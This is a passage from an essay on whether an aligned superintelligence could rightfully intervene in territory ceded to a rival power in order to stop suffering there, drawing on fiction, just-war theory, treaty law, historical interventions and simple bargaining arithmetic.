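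The charge of hypocrisy is less persuasive. If a thief pulls a child out of a river, his past thefts don't make the rescue wrong, and the child has no reason to wait for a more honest rescuer. A bad record is mainly a reason to doubt the rescuer's motives. That doubt would be reasonable if an aligned superintelligence invaded on behalf of the rival's animals while humans in its own territory still ran factory farms.

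The rival could use the same argument to justify an invasion, claiming that it wanted to free the aligned side's farm animals even if it cared nothing for them. Ending factory farming at home would remove this pretext and make the aligned side's own claims about animals easier to believe.

### Rescuers with unfamiliar values

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2009 story "Three Worlds Collide", a human spaceship meets the Babyeaters, aliens who have hundreds of young and eat most of them. The young are conscious and die slowly. The Babyeaters consider eating their young the essence of morality and urge the humans to do the same. Humans have better weapons, and the crew discuss whether to conquer the species to save its children.

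Then a third, much more powerful species arrives. The Super Happies have removed pain from their own lives, and they are as appalled that humans let their children suffer as the humans are by the Babyeaters. They propose to alter all three species. The Babyeaters would eat their young before they became conscious, and humans would lose the capacity for pain and embarrassment. The Super Happies would adopt some of the others' values in return, and humans would also have to eat babies, but only ones that had never been conscious. In one ending, humanity submits. In the other, the humans blow up a star to cut the route to their worlds, killing billions of their own people, and the Super Happies still transform the Babyeaters.

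Most readers want to save the alien Babyeaters' children but leave the humans alone, and it is hard to find a principle that supports both. Respect for sovereignty would forbid both interventions, while a simple duty to end suffering would allow both. Tesón offers a way to separate the cases, because he thinks only the victims can refuse a rescue. In his view, people who aren't being tortured can't refuse help on behalf of those who are, even by appealing to the community they share. The adult Babyeaters therefore have no say over their children's rescue, but adult humans can refuse to have their own pain removed.

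The test is harder to apply to human children, who can't give an informed refusal and whose parents are, on this view, bystanders. One could argue that ordinary childhood pain is part of a life the child will later endorse, but the Babyeaters could say something similar about the few of their children who survive. The difference is that most Babyeater children don't live to endorse anything. A mind the rival had designed to approve of its own agony would raise the same problem.

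The changes also differ in size. Stopping the Babyeaters from eating conscious young would remove one practice, whereas eliminating a species' pain and embarrassment would give it a different kind of life. This point resembles Walzer's objection to the Swedish chemical and suggests that rescuers should make the smallest change that ends the suffering.

The philosopher David Pearce, who hopes to abolish suffering through biotechnology, has suggested that humanity's descendants might send "cosmic rescue missions" to worlds where other creatures suffer. Tomasik has argued that spreading into space would probably cause more suffering than it relieved. He reasons that planets with sentient life may be rare or out of reach, while colonists could take wildlife and suffering software wherever they went.

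Sovereignty would not be an obstacle to a rescue on a wild planet, because it has no ruler who could object. Ceded territory does have a ruler, but the aligned side has a stronger duty to its inhabitants because it helped give the rival control of the territory by signing the agreement, while it did nothing to cause the suffering of unknown aliens. The aligned side would also know more about the inhabitants of ceded territory. Rescuers sent to an unknown world might arrive to find that they had completely misunderstood its creatures.

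### Whether signing gives up the right to rescue

The rival could reply that the aligned side agreed to stay out. The strength of this reply depends on the agreement's wording. If the aligned side promised to respect the border as long as the rival kept the protection clause, a breach releases it from that promise. Similarly, under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a material breach by one party to a two-party treaty entitles the other to suspend or end it. But that could put the whole treaty at risk, including the peace. The settlement would do better to provide that a serious breach suspends only the rival's protection from entry, and only in the place where the breach occurs.

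A settlement might instead contain an unconditional promise never to enter the ceded territory. On Tesón's view, the aligned side could not sign away the inhabitants' claim to be rescued, because that claim belongs to the inhabitants. A person who has promised never to enter a neighbour's house should still go in if a child is screaming there. The Vienna Convention also makes a treaty void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule from which states can't exempt themselves, such as the bans on genocide and slavery. However, most international lawyers also count the ban on aggressive war as a peremptory norm, so this doctrine does not clearly favour an invasion.

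A serious objection is that if no promise to stay out could ever bind the aligned side, the rival would know this and might prefer war to a border it could not rely on. A right meant to protect the inhabitants could then leave them worse off. In the case of the neighbour's house, nobody had to make such a promise to prevent a war.

The two positions can be partly reconciled. The aligned side can promise not to interfere in many things, such as how the rival uses its land or what it believes, and keep its word even when it hates the result. It should refuse to promise that it will stay out whatever the rival does, because it already expects that it might have to break that promise, which would make offering it deceptive. A settlement that required this promise would come close to what Margalit calls a rotten compromise.

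### A right of entry in the treaty

The alternative is to state the right of entry openly in the agreement. States have occasionally done so. The African Union's founding treaty, adopted in 2000, gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in response to war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. More than fifty governments have accepted it, so such a term does not always prevent agreement.

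Member states may have accepted the African Union's right to intervene partly because they did not expect anyone to use it. In December 2015 the Union's security council approved sending 5,000 troops to Burundi, where the government was killing opponents. Burundi's president said his country would fight the troops as invaders, and the next month the other heads of state decided not to send them. The Union has never used the right against a government's will.

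A right to intervene can also lead to a lasting occupation, as it did in Cyprus. When the island became independent in 1960, a treaty allowed Britain, Greece and Turkey each to act alone to restore the constitutional order if joint action proved impossible. In July 1974 the military government of Greece backed a coup there. Turkey invaded five days later, citing the treaty. The coup collapsed within days, but Turkey attacked again in August and ended up holding more than a third of the island, where its troops remain. About 160,000 Greek Cypriots lost their homes.

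A rival would judge a right of entry with Cyprus in mind. In the example at the start, war would destroy 20 of 100 disputed units. The rival could expect 32 units from war and the aligned side 48, so the aligned side would cede at most 52. Suppose the rival thinks there is a chance *e* that the aligned side will use the right of entry as a pretext to take everything. The rival then needs 32/(1 − *e*) units to expect as much from an agreement as from war. With a 10% chance of abuse it would need 35.6 units, and with a 25% chance, 42.7. Above about 38%, it would need more than 52 units, and no agreement would be possible.

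An explicit right of entry need not prevent agreement, but it becomes a larger obstacle when trust is low. The parties could lower *e* by limiting what the right allows. The treaty might let rescuers remove inhabitants or shut down particular machines but not hold land, and it might cap the size of the force. The jointly built enforcer discussed earlier could enter instead of the aligned side's own army. The rival might still discount such limits because in Libya the Security Council ruled out an occupation, and the coalition helped overthrow the government without one. A cap on the number and type of weapons would be more convincing than a limit on the purpose of entry, because the rival could check it at the border.

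Even Cobden could accept a term like this, since he opposed only interference without the other state's consent, and the rival would have consented when it signed.

### When a rescue does more harm than the breach

Even a rescue that violates nobody's rights could leave the inhabitants worse off. The rival might kill them as the rescuers approached, or use them as hostages. In Kosovo, most of the expulsions took place during NATO's bombing campaign. A rescue could also start the general war that the settlement was meant to prevent.

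Suppose the aligned side holds 70 units of territory and the rival 30, and the rival has a 40% chance of winning a general war. The rival breaks the protection clause in *b* of its units. A rescue ends the breach unless it leads to general war, which happens with probability *x*. If the rival wins that war, the breach continues, and the rival treats the conquered 70 units in the same way. The rescue frees *b*(1 − 0.4*x*) units on average and loses 0.4 × 70*x* = 28*x*. It does more good than harm as long as

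*x* < *b* / (28 + 0.4*b*).

The limit is about 3.5% for a breach in a single unit and 75% for a breach throughout the rival's 30 units. The calculation leaves out the damage from the war itself, which would lower both limits, and the deterrent effect of a rescue on later breaches, which would raise them. It supports the view, shared by Walzer, Rawls and Tesón, that only grave wrongs justify an invasion. They base that view on principles about communities and persons, whereas here it follows from the risk alone.

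The rival could exploit this by breaking the clause in one more unit each year. Each new breach would be too small to justify a 5% risk of war, although all thirty together would justify a far larger risk. The aligned side would have to treat the breaches as a single cumulative wrong and say in advance at what total it would act. Under the formula, that total is just over 1.4 units for a 5% risk. Waiting that long means abandoning the first victims for a time, which is hard to defend to them.

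Rescuers might be able to help digital minds with less danger by cutting the power to a facility and keeping it off, without capturing anything or getting anyone out. A mind in pain stops feeling it when its computer stops, and if the stored data survive, someone can restart the mind later in better conditions. This would provoke the rival less than an invasion, and the victims would not experience the wait, however long it took to negotiate their release.

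Intervening by cutting the power to a whole region could go wrong. The rival might keep copies running elsewhere or delete the stored minds in retaliation. The outage could also kill humans and animals who depend on the same supply for air or heat. Rescuers would have to be nearby, since help from another star would take years to arrive.
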